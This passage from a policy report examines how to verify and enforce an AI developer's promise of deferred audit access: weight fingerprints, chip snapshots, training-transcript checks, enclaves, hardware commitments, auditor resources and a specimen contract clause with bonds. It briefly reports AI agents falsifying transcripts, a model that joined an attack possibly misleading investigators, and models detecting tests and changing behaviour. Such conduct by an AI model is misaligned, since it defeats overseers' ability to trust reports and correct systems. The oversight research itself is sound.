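A matching fingerprint proves only that the file hasn't changed since Larkfield fingerprinted it, not that the file was accurate at the time. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, and a transcript falsified before it was fingerprinted would still match. The fingerprint also can't rebuild the file if Larkfield loses it, so somebody else should hold an encrypted copy.

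The fingerprint also doesn't show that customers are using this model. Inspectors of Huawei's code faced the same problem. The auditor can test this if Larkfield keeps a log of its answers and the settings that produced them. Larkfield first deposits a fingerprint of the whole log. The auditor then picks 300 answers at random and tries to reproduce them with the fingerprinted weights. If 1% of the logged answers came from a different model, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Larkfield could leave answers out of the log, so the auditor should also ask some questions as an ordinary customer and check that the answers appear in the log.

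Even then, Larkfield might have a second model that it never told anyone about. To rule that out, an inspector has to account for the chips.

### Chips that record what they trained

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips keep evidence of how they are used. At random moments, built-in software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory to the developer's storage, and save a hash of the copy where the developer couldn't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

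Later an inspector picks some chips at random, checks them for tampering and reads the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a "training transcript", which contains the data, settings and checkpoints of the run that the snapshot came from. The inspector tests the transcript by repeating a short stretch of training from one checkpoint and seeing whether the result is close to the next. The two will rarely be identical, because small hardware differences change the result even when the same run is repeated. The inspector does this work on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the developer doesn't have to hand over its data.

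The inspector needs to check relatively few chips. Suppose a secret training run occupies 1% of Larkfield's chips for a month, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. A chip in the run then has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot from it, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.95% chance of exposing the run. Checking 242 chips gives the inspector a 90% chance of finding at least one that exposes it. Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more chips. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 770 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations. For a run of about 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, 60 checks would be enough.

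Shavit calls this a high-level design and leaves several problems open. Companies already own large numbers of chips without the necessary security features. Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling, and would need an exemption until inspectors could tell that work apart from training. Above all, nobody had a proven way to detect a forged transcript, and researchers had already fooled an earlier version of the test.

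Most later work has been on checking transcripts. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, had the developer commit to a random seed in advance. They also used a model's brief, unusually good performance on data it has just seen to help an inspector test whether the developer used that data. Their checks caught every attack then known from earlier research. But Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that a model could pass such a check and still have trained on additional, undeclared data.

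Liu and Sharma's own system takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every update, links the records in a chain and repeats a random few of the updates. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). On the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. In the faster version, the inspector has to assume that the developer can't forge the output of a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. This is a strong assumption if the developer has skilled engineers and a strong reason to cheat.

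Two other designs address when to choose the sample, a problem specific to deferred inspections. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer deposits a hash of its saved training states (checkpoints) after the run, and an auditor then opens a random selection. *SciCheck* (2026) makes the selection at the end of each pass through the data, so the developer can delete the other checkpoints to save storage. But if a new suspicion arises two years later, the auditor can't check the segments whose checkpoints were deleted. A pledge of deferred access should therefore require the developer to keep more checkpoints than *SciCheck* requires.

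### Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides the data inside from the machine's owner. Larkfield could load its weights into an enclave, and the auditor could load its test questions into the same one. Both would receive the score, but neither would see the other's files. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that if customers' requests also run in an enclave, the auditor can check that the model it tested is the one customers use.

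Some AI chips already have this feature, and researchers have built prototypes of such private tests. But *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) noted that the versions available for graphics chips at the time couldn't protect a job spread over several chips, as the largest models require. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Developers with older chips may have to replace them. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government. An enclave is probably good enough to stop an auditor from stealing a competitor's secrets, but a developer that owns the chips has years to attack them in private.

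A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a protected chip. It lets the developer prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The statement could be, for example, that a model with a certain fingerprint came from a certain training run. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. According to Liu and Sharma, one recent system takes just under a second to prove a single training update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with 100 billion parameters would need almost three hours per update, and 100,000 updates would take about thirty years. Proving that a finished model gave a particular answer takes much less computation.

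Both methods work only for claims that a computer can check. They could show that a model scored below 20 on a biology test, but not that the test was a good one.

### Commitments that the hardware enforces

Petrie and colleagues also propose hardware to enforce a developer's promises. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The owner could make a "binding commitment" by setting a rule for a fixed term, during which even the owner couldn't remove it and other parties could verify that it was in force.

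The weak point is the end of the term, when the owner could let the rule lapse. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that owners also commit to renewing early. Suppose Larkfield's rule runs until 31 December and it has promised to renew by 30 September. If it hasn't renewed by 1 October, everyone knows that it may be about to back out. The chips will still enforce the old rule for three months, which gives customers and governments time to respond.

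The processor can enforce only what it can check, such as whether the owner holds a licence. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that refuse to start very large training runs without a time-limited licence, which an authority would grant after an audit. If Larkfield bound its chips to such a rule and then put off the audit, it would lose the ability to train its next big model. But whoever issued the licences would have great power over Larkfield, and Larkfield's work could stop by accident if the auditor went bankrupt. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting chips fall back on a basic set of permitted uses when a licence expires, which would limit the damage.

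None of this hardware was ready when they wrote. They call the mechanisms rough sketches and aren't confident that all of them are feasible. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers of the technology could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. The table separates tools that Larkfield could use now from those that are mainly proposals.

| Tool | How far it has got | Main weakness |
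|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Standard software | Says nothing about other files |
| Staff interviews | In use | People can lie or leave |
| Signed training records | Working software for small models of tables and images, *AIBoMGen* (2026) | Not built for large language models |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, Liu and Sharma | Leading models are far larger |
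| Secure enclaves | In some AI chips; prototype audits | May not withstand a government's attack |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Very small models | Far too slow for leading models |
| Recording a cluster's network traffic | Outline of a device, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) | Someone has to build it and both sides have to trust it |
| Snapshots taken by chips | Design, Shavit | Most chips in use lack the necessary features |
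| Binding commitments in hardware | Rough sketch, Petrie and colleagues | Depends on a processor that both sides trust |

### How much an auditor needs

Even perfectly preserved evidence is of little use to an auditor who lacks the compute to run the model or is allowed only fifty queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how these limits affect an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it had, and how large it was.

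Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models for the fairness task, in which a probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates considerably, but access to the models' internals hardly helped. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which an auditor can measure without looking inside.

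The second task tested whether probes could detect a developer cheating by sometimes answering a question with the model's response to a different one. Probes given only the final yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries were allowed. They did better when given the model's raw score and some of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer. Extra queries stopped helping much after about 100 per model.

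The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues measured how often a probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, a probe with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with all 3,000. Adding deeper layers barely improved the score.

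Those scores are for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds of lies, and more transcripts often lowered it. So an auditor that practised on the developer's examples could be very confident and still miss a new kind of deception.

The "compute" in the paper's title is the size of the probe, which never exceeded 200,000 parameters per layer of access. It doesn't include the cost of running a large model, which would be a major expense for an auditor who wants to revive a retired one. The experiments also cover only three tasks, so their numbers are a rough guide. Together with some basic statistics, they suggest that a pledge should reserve:

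- Access to the model's output probabilities and the hidden layer nearest the output, plus the earlier layers for use if the auditor suspects faked answers.
- About 10,000 queries for each rate that the auditor wants to measure to within one percentage point, and 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 tries.
- A few thousand transcripts that someone has reliably labelled as honest or deceptive, covering several kinds of deception.
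- Enough chips to run the model at that volume, on dates fixed in advance, with somebody named to pay for them.
- Analysis tools that don't depend on the model under investigation.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why that last item is necessary. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and unusually generous query limits, but they had only six days on its premises to answer seven agreed questions. They couldn't read everything in that time, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations on it.

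### Milestones before access is due

An outsider who waits two years to find out whether Larkfield kept its evidence will find out too late. Shavit suggests steps that companies could take early, such as publishing hashed training transcripts, building neutral computing clusters and practising chip inspections. For Larkfield's two-year promise, a timetable might look like this:

| When | What outsiders can see | What it guards against |
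|---|---|---|
| Day of the promise | The third party publishes the fingerprints and the date | A different file at the inspection |
| After one month | A custodian confirms that it holds an encrypted copy | Loss or deletion |
| After three months | The auditor starts the model from the stored files and reproduces 100 logged answers | Missing software or the wrong weights |
| After twelve months | The auditor confirms its staff clearances, query quota and booked chips | A last-minute claim that nothing is ready |
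| Sixty days before retirement | Larkfield announces the date, and the auditor repeats the restart | A model that nobody can run any more |

The restart is the most informative of these, because it tests the weights, the software and the hardware together. Larkfield could rehearse it on a model it has already retired, which would put fewer of its current secrets at risk. Passing would show that Larkfield can give access, though it could still refuse when the inspection is due. If the restart fails after three months, Larkfield still has twenty-one months to fix the problem, and the engineers who know how are probably still there.

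## What separated kept promises from postponed ones, and a clause built on it

Larkfield's milestones would show whether it can give access, but whether it does depends largely on the terms it signed. The record of nine earlier promises and one law suggests which terms matter.

| Promise | What made access due | What delay cost the promisor | Who judged compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
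| AI companies at Bletchley, 2023: tests before release | Each release, on a date the company chose | Some reputation | Nobody | By April 2024 one company had reportedly given access and three had not |
| White House accord, 2026: an outside audit | Hiring due by 31 December; no date for access | Some reputation | A committee of each company's own board | Not yet due |
| North Korea, 1994: inspection of past nuclear work | Progress on reactors that others were building | Later delivery of reactor parts | Each government for itself | Never happened |
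| Test-ban treaty, 1996: on-site inspections | Ratification by 44 named states | Nothing | Nobody | Nine ratifications short after thirty years |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1987: missile inspections | Thirty days after two ratifications | The other side could shut its own sites | Each other | Began on time |
| Iran, 2021: camera recordings | Sanctions relief or a restored nuclear deal | Eventually, the return of UN sanctions | The UN Security Council | Never handed over |
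| China, 2022: full audit inspections | A yearly finding by the inspectors | A trading ban after three obstructed years | The inspectors | Access in the second year |
| Facebook, 2018: data for researchers | The company's readiness, then a funders' deadline | Some reputation | Nobody who could compel it | Months late, with half the American users missing |
| Huawei, 2016: code that matches its equipment | Dates that could slip | An embarrassing yearly report | A board with a British official in the chair | Full code early, matching years late |
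| EU AI Act, 2026: no promise needed | A request from the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover | The Commission, then the courts | Formal investigations expected |

Only the missile inspections and the Chinese audits gave outsiders roughly what they wanted when they wanted it. In both, the promisor could not delay the date by working slowly, and it would have lost something it valued if it had shut the inspectors out. The inspectors also chose what to look at.

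Setting a date did little by itself. Facebook and Huawei both missed their dates and forfeited nothing. Vague conditions worked even less well, because the promisor could reinterpret them. The *Agreed Framework* required North Korea to comply fully before the key reactor parts arrived. By 1996, according to NTI, North Korea was refusing to give inspectors information about its fuel rods until the new reactor was running, which would have been after those parts arrived. Iran's promise to release its recordings had the same weakness, because Iran and the IAEA had described the condition for release differently.

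The cases give conflicting evidence about how much a penalty can achieve. China could have opened the audit files at any time and did so when a ban was approaching, whereas Huawei couldn't yet do what it had promised. A good clause therefore has to give the developer a reason to comply and reveal early whether it can.

The nine promises also offer little direct evidence about who should judge, because none had a fully neutral judge. In the Chinese case, the inspectors judged their own access, and it went well. The argument for a neutral judge rests mainly on what went wrong without one, as when North Korea and the United States each declared the other in default.

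### Why access followed the threat in China but not in Iran

China and Iran both faced penalties designed to be hard to block. But Chinese companies still had their stock listings and could keep them if China complied, whereas Iran had already lost most of its benefits and could not regain them just by readmitting inspectors. Running the countdown to delisting also took less courage, because no government had to start a dispute to trigger it.

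A drafter can copy the better design in each of these respects, but can't do much about what the promisor could lose by granting access. An inspector in Hong Kong might learn who a state company's customers are, and one in Iran might reveal where the surviving uranium is. Murphy reported that in November 2026 four Western governments, one of which had bombed the sites it wanted inspected, accused Iran of "stonewalling".

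This was probably the bigger difference. If so, even the Chinese terms might not have opened Iran's bombed sites to inspectors. An AI developer is more like China, since it wants customers and investors and its data centres aren't under attack. But a developer that thinks it will lose its weights if it allows an inspection may behave more like Iran.

### What so few cases can support

Two successes with several features in common can't show which feature mattered. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and likewise accepts that six cases can suggest a pattern but can't establish its cause. Rost also found that the most capable AI systems had some of the weakest institutions, so Rost couldn't separate the effects of capability from those of institutional strength. The same problem arises here because most promises with little at stake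 came from companies and most strict ones came from states.

These cases are also in the table because they involve delayed or disputed access. Developers that let auditors in on time seldom make the news, so the table probably exaggerates how often promisors stall.

Even the missile treaty is a doubtful model. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, question whether it was as demanding as it looks, because it is judged against the arms production of a Soviet system that was about to disappear.

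Companies also differ from states. A bond is more practical with a company because a court can order it to pay. But a company can go bankrupt or be bought, and its models go out of date much faster than missiles do.

### A specimen clause

Suppose Larkfield signs the following terms on 1 March 2027 with Ashby, an invented audit firm.

1. Larkfield will give Ashby, or a named substitute if Ashby cannot act, thirty working days of access to every model it has trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, released or not. Access covers weights, training records, test results and staff.
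2. Access begins on 1 October 2027, or thirty-five working days before anyone except Larkfield's staff and testers can use a new model of that size, whichever is earlier.
3. Ashby alone chooses what to examine and whom to interview. Larkfield may decide where Ashby views secret material and may forbid copying, but may not withhold it.
4. On signature, Larkfield deposits with a custodian a list of these models and fingerprints of their files. It adds an encrypted copy of the files within thirty days, updates the deposit monthly, and deletes none of the originals until Ashby has reported.
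5. Larkfield posts a bond of $60 million and forfeits part of it for each month after the due date in which Ashby does not certify full access.
6. A judge whom an arbitration body appoints, and whom neither side can dismiss, settles any dispute within ten working days and publishes the decision.
7. If Ashby still lacks full access thirty days after the due date, the custodian opens its copy to Ashby and announces that it has done so. It needs no further instruction.
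8. Larkfield may postpone the due date once, by one month, if it pays $3 million in advance and publishes its reason. It may not release a new model of that size during the month.
9. Forfeits pause only while a written legal order forbids access. Larkfield must tell Ashby within one day of any government request to delay.

Line 1 identifies the models by size so that Larkfield can't avoid the clause by calling a new model an "update". It includes unreleased models because an internal prototype can also do harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Naming the auditor avoids a long search, but Larkfield might pick a friendly firm. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the developer and that people observe a cooling-off period before moving between the two.

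Because line 2 sets a fixed date, Larkfield can't put off access by delaying a launch. The earlier trigger prevents it from launching before it gives access. A public preview counts as a release because outsiders can use the model. The five spare days give Ashby time to raise an alarm.

Line 3 is modelled on the American inspections in China, where the inspectors alone chose which audits to examine and also chose their witnesses. The PCAOB records that its staff sent the Chinese regulator a list of witnesses on 22 August 2022 and completed the scheduled testimony on 11 November. Ashby could also name the engineers it wants some weeks ahead. That would give them time to rehearse, but Larkfield couldn't claim that they were all unavailable.

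Preservation starts when the agreement is signed because evidence can disappear before inspectors arrive. In 1999, according to NTI, the IAEA reported that critical parts of an unfinished North Korean reactor had been missing since its inspectors first arrived in 1994. Iran's lost camera data left a similar gap in the evidence. With an inventory taken on the first day, Ashby at least knows what should be there.

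The judge in line 6 has to rule quickly, because a ruling after the launch would not help. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US body that inspects audits, and that nonprofit could appoint the judges.

Line 7 reverses the default Iran announced for its recordings. If no one acts, the files are opened instead of erased. The custodian and the judge should each hold half the key, so that neither can open the copy alone. But a custodian can't make engineers answer questions, which is one reason to have a bond as well.

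### Setting the bond

The forfeits rise as the delay grows:

| If Ashby has not certified access by | Larkfield forfeits | Total forfeited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2027 | $4 million | $4 million |
| 1 December 2027 | $6 million | $10 million |
| 1 January 2028 | $8 million | $18 million |
| 1 February 2028 | $10 million | $28 million |
| 1 March 2028 | $12 million | $40 million |
| 1 April 2028 | $20 million | $60 million |

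Suppose granting access would cost Larkfield $10 million. As in the earlier examples, Larkfield weights future costs at 0.8 and sees a 10% chance each month that the obligation will disappear. Waiting out October would mean a $4 million forfeit plus an expected access cost of $9 million. To Larkfield, that feels like 0.8 × ($4 million + $9 million) = $10.4 million, slightly more than the cost of granting access now. Any first forfeit above $3.5 million would make waiting seem worse than granting access.

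The forfeits rise because nobody knows in March what access will cost in October. If the cost has doubled to $20 million, Larkfield will wait through October and November, forfeiting $10 million. Waiting through December as well would feel like losing $20.8 million (0.8 × (8 + 18)), which is more than access costs, so Larkfield lets Ashby in at the start of December, two months late. Because the last payment is large, Larkfield can still save $20 million by complying even in March 2028.

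Larkfield loses the money unless Ashby certifies that it has access, so nobody has to prove a breach. If Ashby withholds the certificate unfairly, Larkfield can go to the judge. The forfeited money should go to a charity with no connection to AI, so that neither Ashby nor the bank holding the bond gains from a dispute.

At these figures, the bond wouldn't deter Larkfield if launching early were worth $200 million to it, because it would launch and pay. A bigger bond would in theory fix this, but an American court may refuse to enforce a sum far above Ashby's loss. The bond is probably easier to enforce where a statute or government contract requires it.

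### Paying to postpone

A clause that allows no exceptions may be broken the first time something goes badly wrong. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses in trade agreements, which let a country temporarily suspend a concession without leaving the agreement. Under the main postwar trade agreement, a country that did this had to compensate the exporters it hurt or face equivalent retaliation.

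They conclude that the penalty for using an escape clause has to be moderate. If it is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, a government under severe pressure at home abandons the agreement.

Larkfield's $3 million shows both limits. In an ordinary October, paying $3 million now and facing access a month later feels like 3 + 0.8 × 9 = $10.2 million, so Larkfield would rather spend $10 million to allow access now. If thieves had just broken into its network, its security staff were busy, and access this month would cost $30 million, it would pay for the delay. If the price were only $1 million, Larkfield would postpone even in an ordinary month. At $25 million, it would do better to break the clause and forfeit $4 million.

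Larkfield has to pay to delay the audit, so it will do so only in a real emergency, and nobody has to decide whether its excuse is true. It also can't release a model during the delay, which stops it from paying for an extra month in order to launch without an audit.

Rosendorff and Milner also note that a government can restrict imports without paying compensation if it accuses foreign exporters of selling at unfairly low prices. An access clause would have the same loophole if it also let Larkfield pause access "for security reasons" without paying.

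In Rosendorff and Milner's model, two identical countries each tolerate the other's escapes because they may need one themselves. Ashby will never need an escape from Larkfield, but it may still accept the exit because, as Rosendorff and Milner argue, flexibility makes an agreement easier to reach.

### Whether a strict clause would put companies off

The most serious objection to the clause is that no developer would sign it. A company that must post a $60 million bond if it promises deep access can promise shallow access instead, and still take credit for keeping its word.

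Downs and colleagues explain that a good record of compliance can mislead, because states may keep their treaties only by signing ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and who blamed most violations on ambiguity or incapacity. They compare these scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. Her district's orchestras rehearse far less than they used to, but at concerts they make about as few mistakes as those of a rival district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

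In their numerical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Similarly, the bond has to be larger when the promised access costs more. If query access cost Larkfield only $4 million, a first forfeit of just over $1.4 million would be enough, compared with $3.5 million for the deeper access.

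The objection is right that stricter terms will sometimes lead developers to promise shallower access. But weaker penalties would not produce deep access either, since a developer could promise it and then not deliver. Downs and colleagues suggest that starting with the few members willing to accept a demanding agreement can be better than weakening it until everyone joins. If one or two developers adopted a clause like Larkfield's, customers would also see what the others had declined to sign.

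Companies accept strict terms when refusing them would lose business. Downs and colleagues describe rules from 1954 that limited the oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded those limits many times over. A convention negotiated in 1978 required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could see, and let ports detain any ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

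AI has no equivalent of the ports yet. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and that insurance could create similar pressure. But Duball describes the White House accord as a continuation of self-regulation, so American developers have little reason to expect a federal requirement soon, and the clause can't itself create pressure to sign it.

### Leaks and the shortage of auditors

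Inspection can also leak weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds that technical information gives the best assurance but increases the security risk. It suggests giving different auditors different levels of access, using a closed "clean room", and limiting how long and how fast auditors can query a system.

Line 3 allows all of this as long as Ashby still sees what it chose. For example, two Ashby employees might study the weights on Larkfield's premises while the rest see only their conclusions. The custodian's copy is harder to justify, because it gives thieves a second target. For the most dangerous models, it may be safer to keep the copy in Larkfield's vault with a second lock that only the custodian can open, although Larkfield could then destroy it.

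Qualified auditors are scarce, and a fixed date is of little use if no auditor is free. Gomez and colleagues note that the shortage is worst for testing the models themselves. Ordinary IT auditors can check many of the access controls and logs, and reviewing a board's decisions requires even less specialised skill. Ashby could therefore hire a few AI specialists and recruit the rest of its team from other industries. Brundage and colleagues also propose consortia and an accreditation programme.

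Gomez and colleagues, however, cite an estimate of one major model release about every 110 days. If Larkfield kept up that pace and promised this access before each release, Ashby's team would spend more than a third of its year there. Developers could at least stagger their dates, unlike the six companies that must all hire auditors by 31 December.

### Governments and the limits of inspection

Line 9 helps against a government that quietly asks Larkfield to keep an auditor out, as Washington did with Britain's AISI. Larkfield has to disclose the request and keeps losing money unless the government issues a legal order. Line 9 can't prevent such an order, but a substitute auditor may still qualify.

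The clause also doesn't protect Larkfield from a government that misuses access. Officials could order the custodian to hand over its copy or compel Ashby to describe what it saw. Splitting the key doesn't help if both holders are under the same government, and sending half abroad might break export controls. A developer that fears its own government has a good reason not to sign, and only a believable promise from that government would remove it.

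Lastly, access does not prove that a model is safe. Rost notes that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to their weights and training logs does not solve this. That may be too pessimistic, since Goyal and colleagues' probes did well on familiar kinds of lies. But an auditor can't know in advance whether a model's lies will be familiar ones.

Ashby's conclusions will also become outdated. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its systems, and they want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding. If Larkfield retrains the model a week after Ashby reports, it will have kept its promise in full, but its customers will be using a model that Ashby never examined. Ashby should therefore state which versions it examined, what it looked for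 and which changes would make its report out of date.
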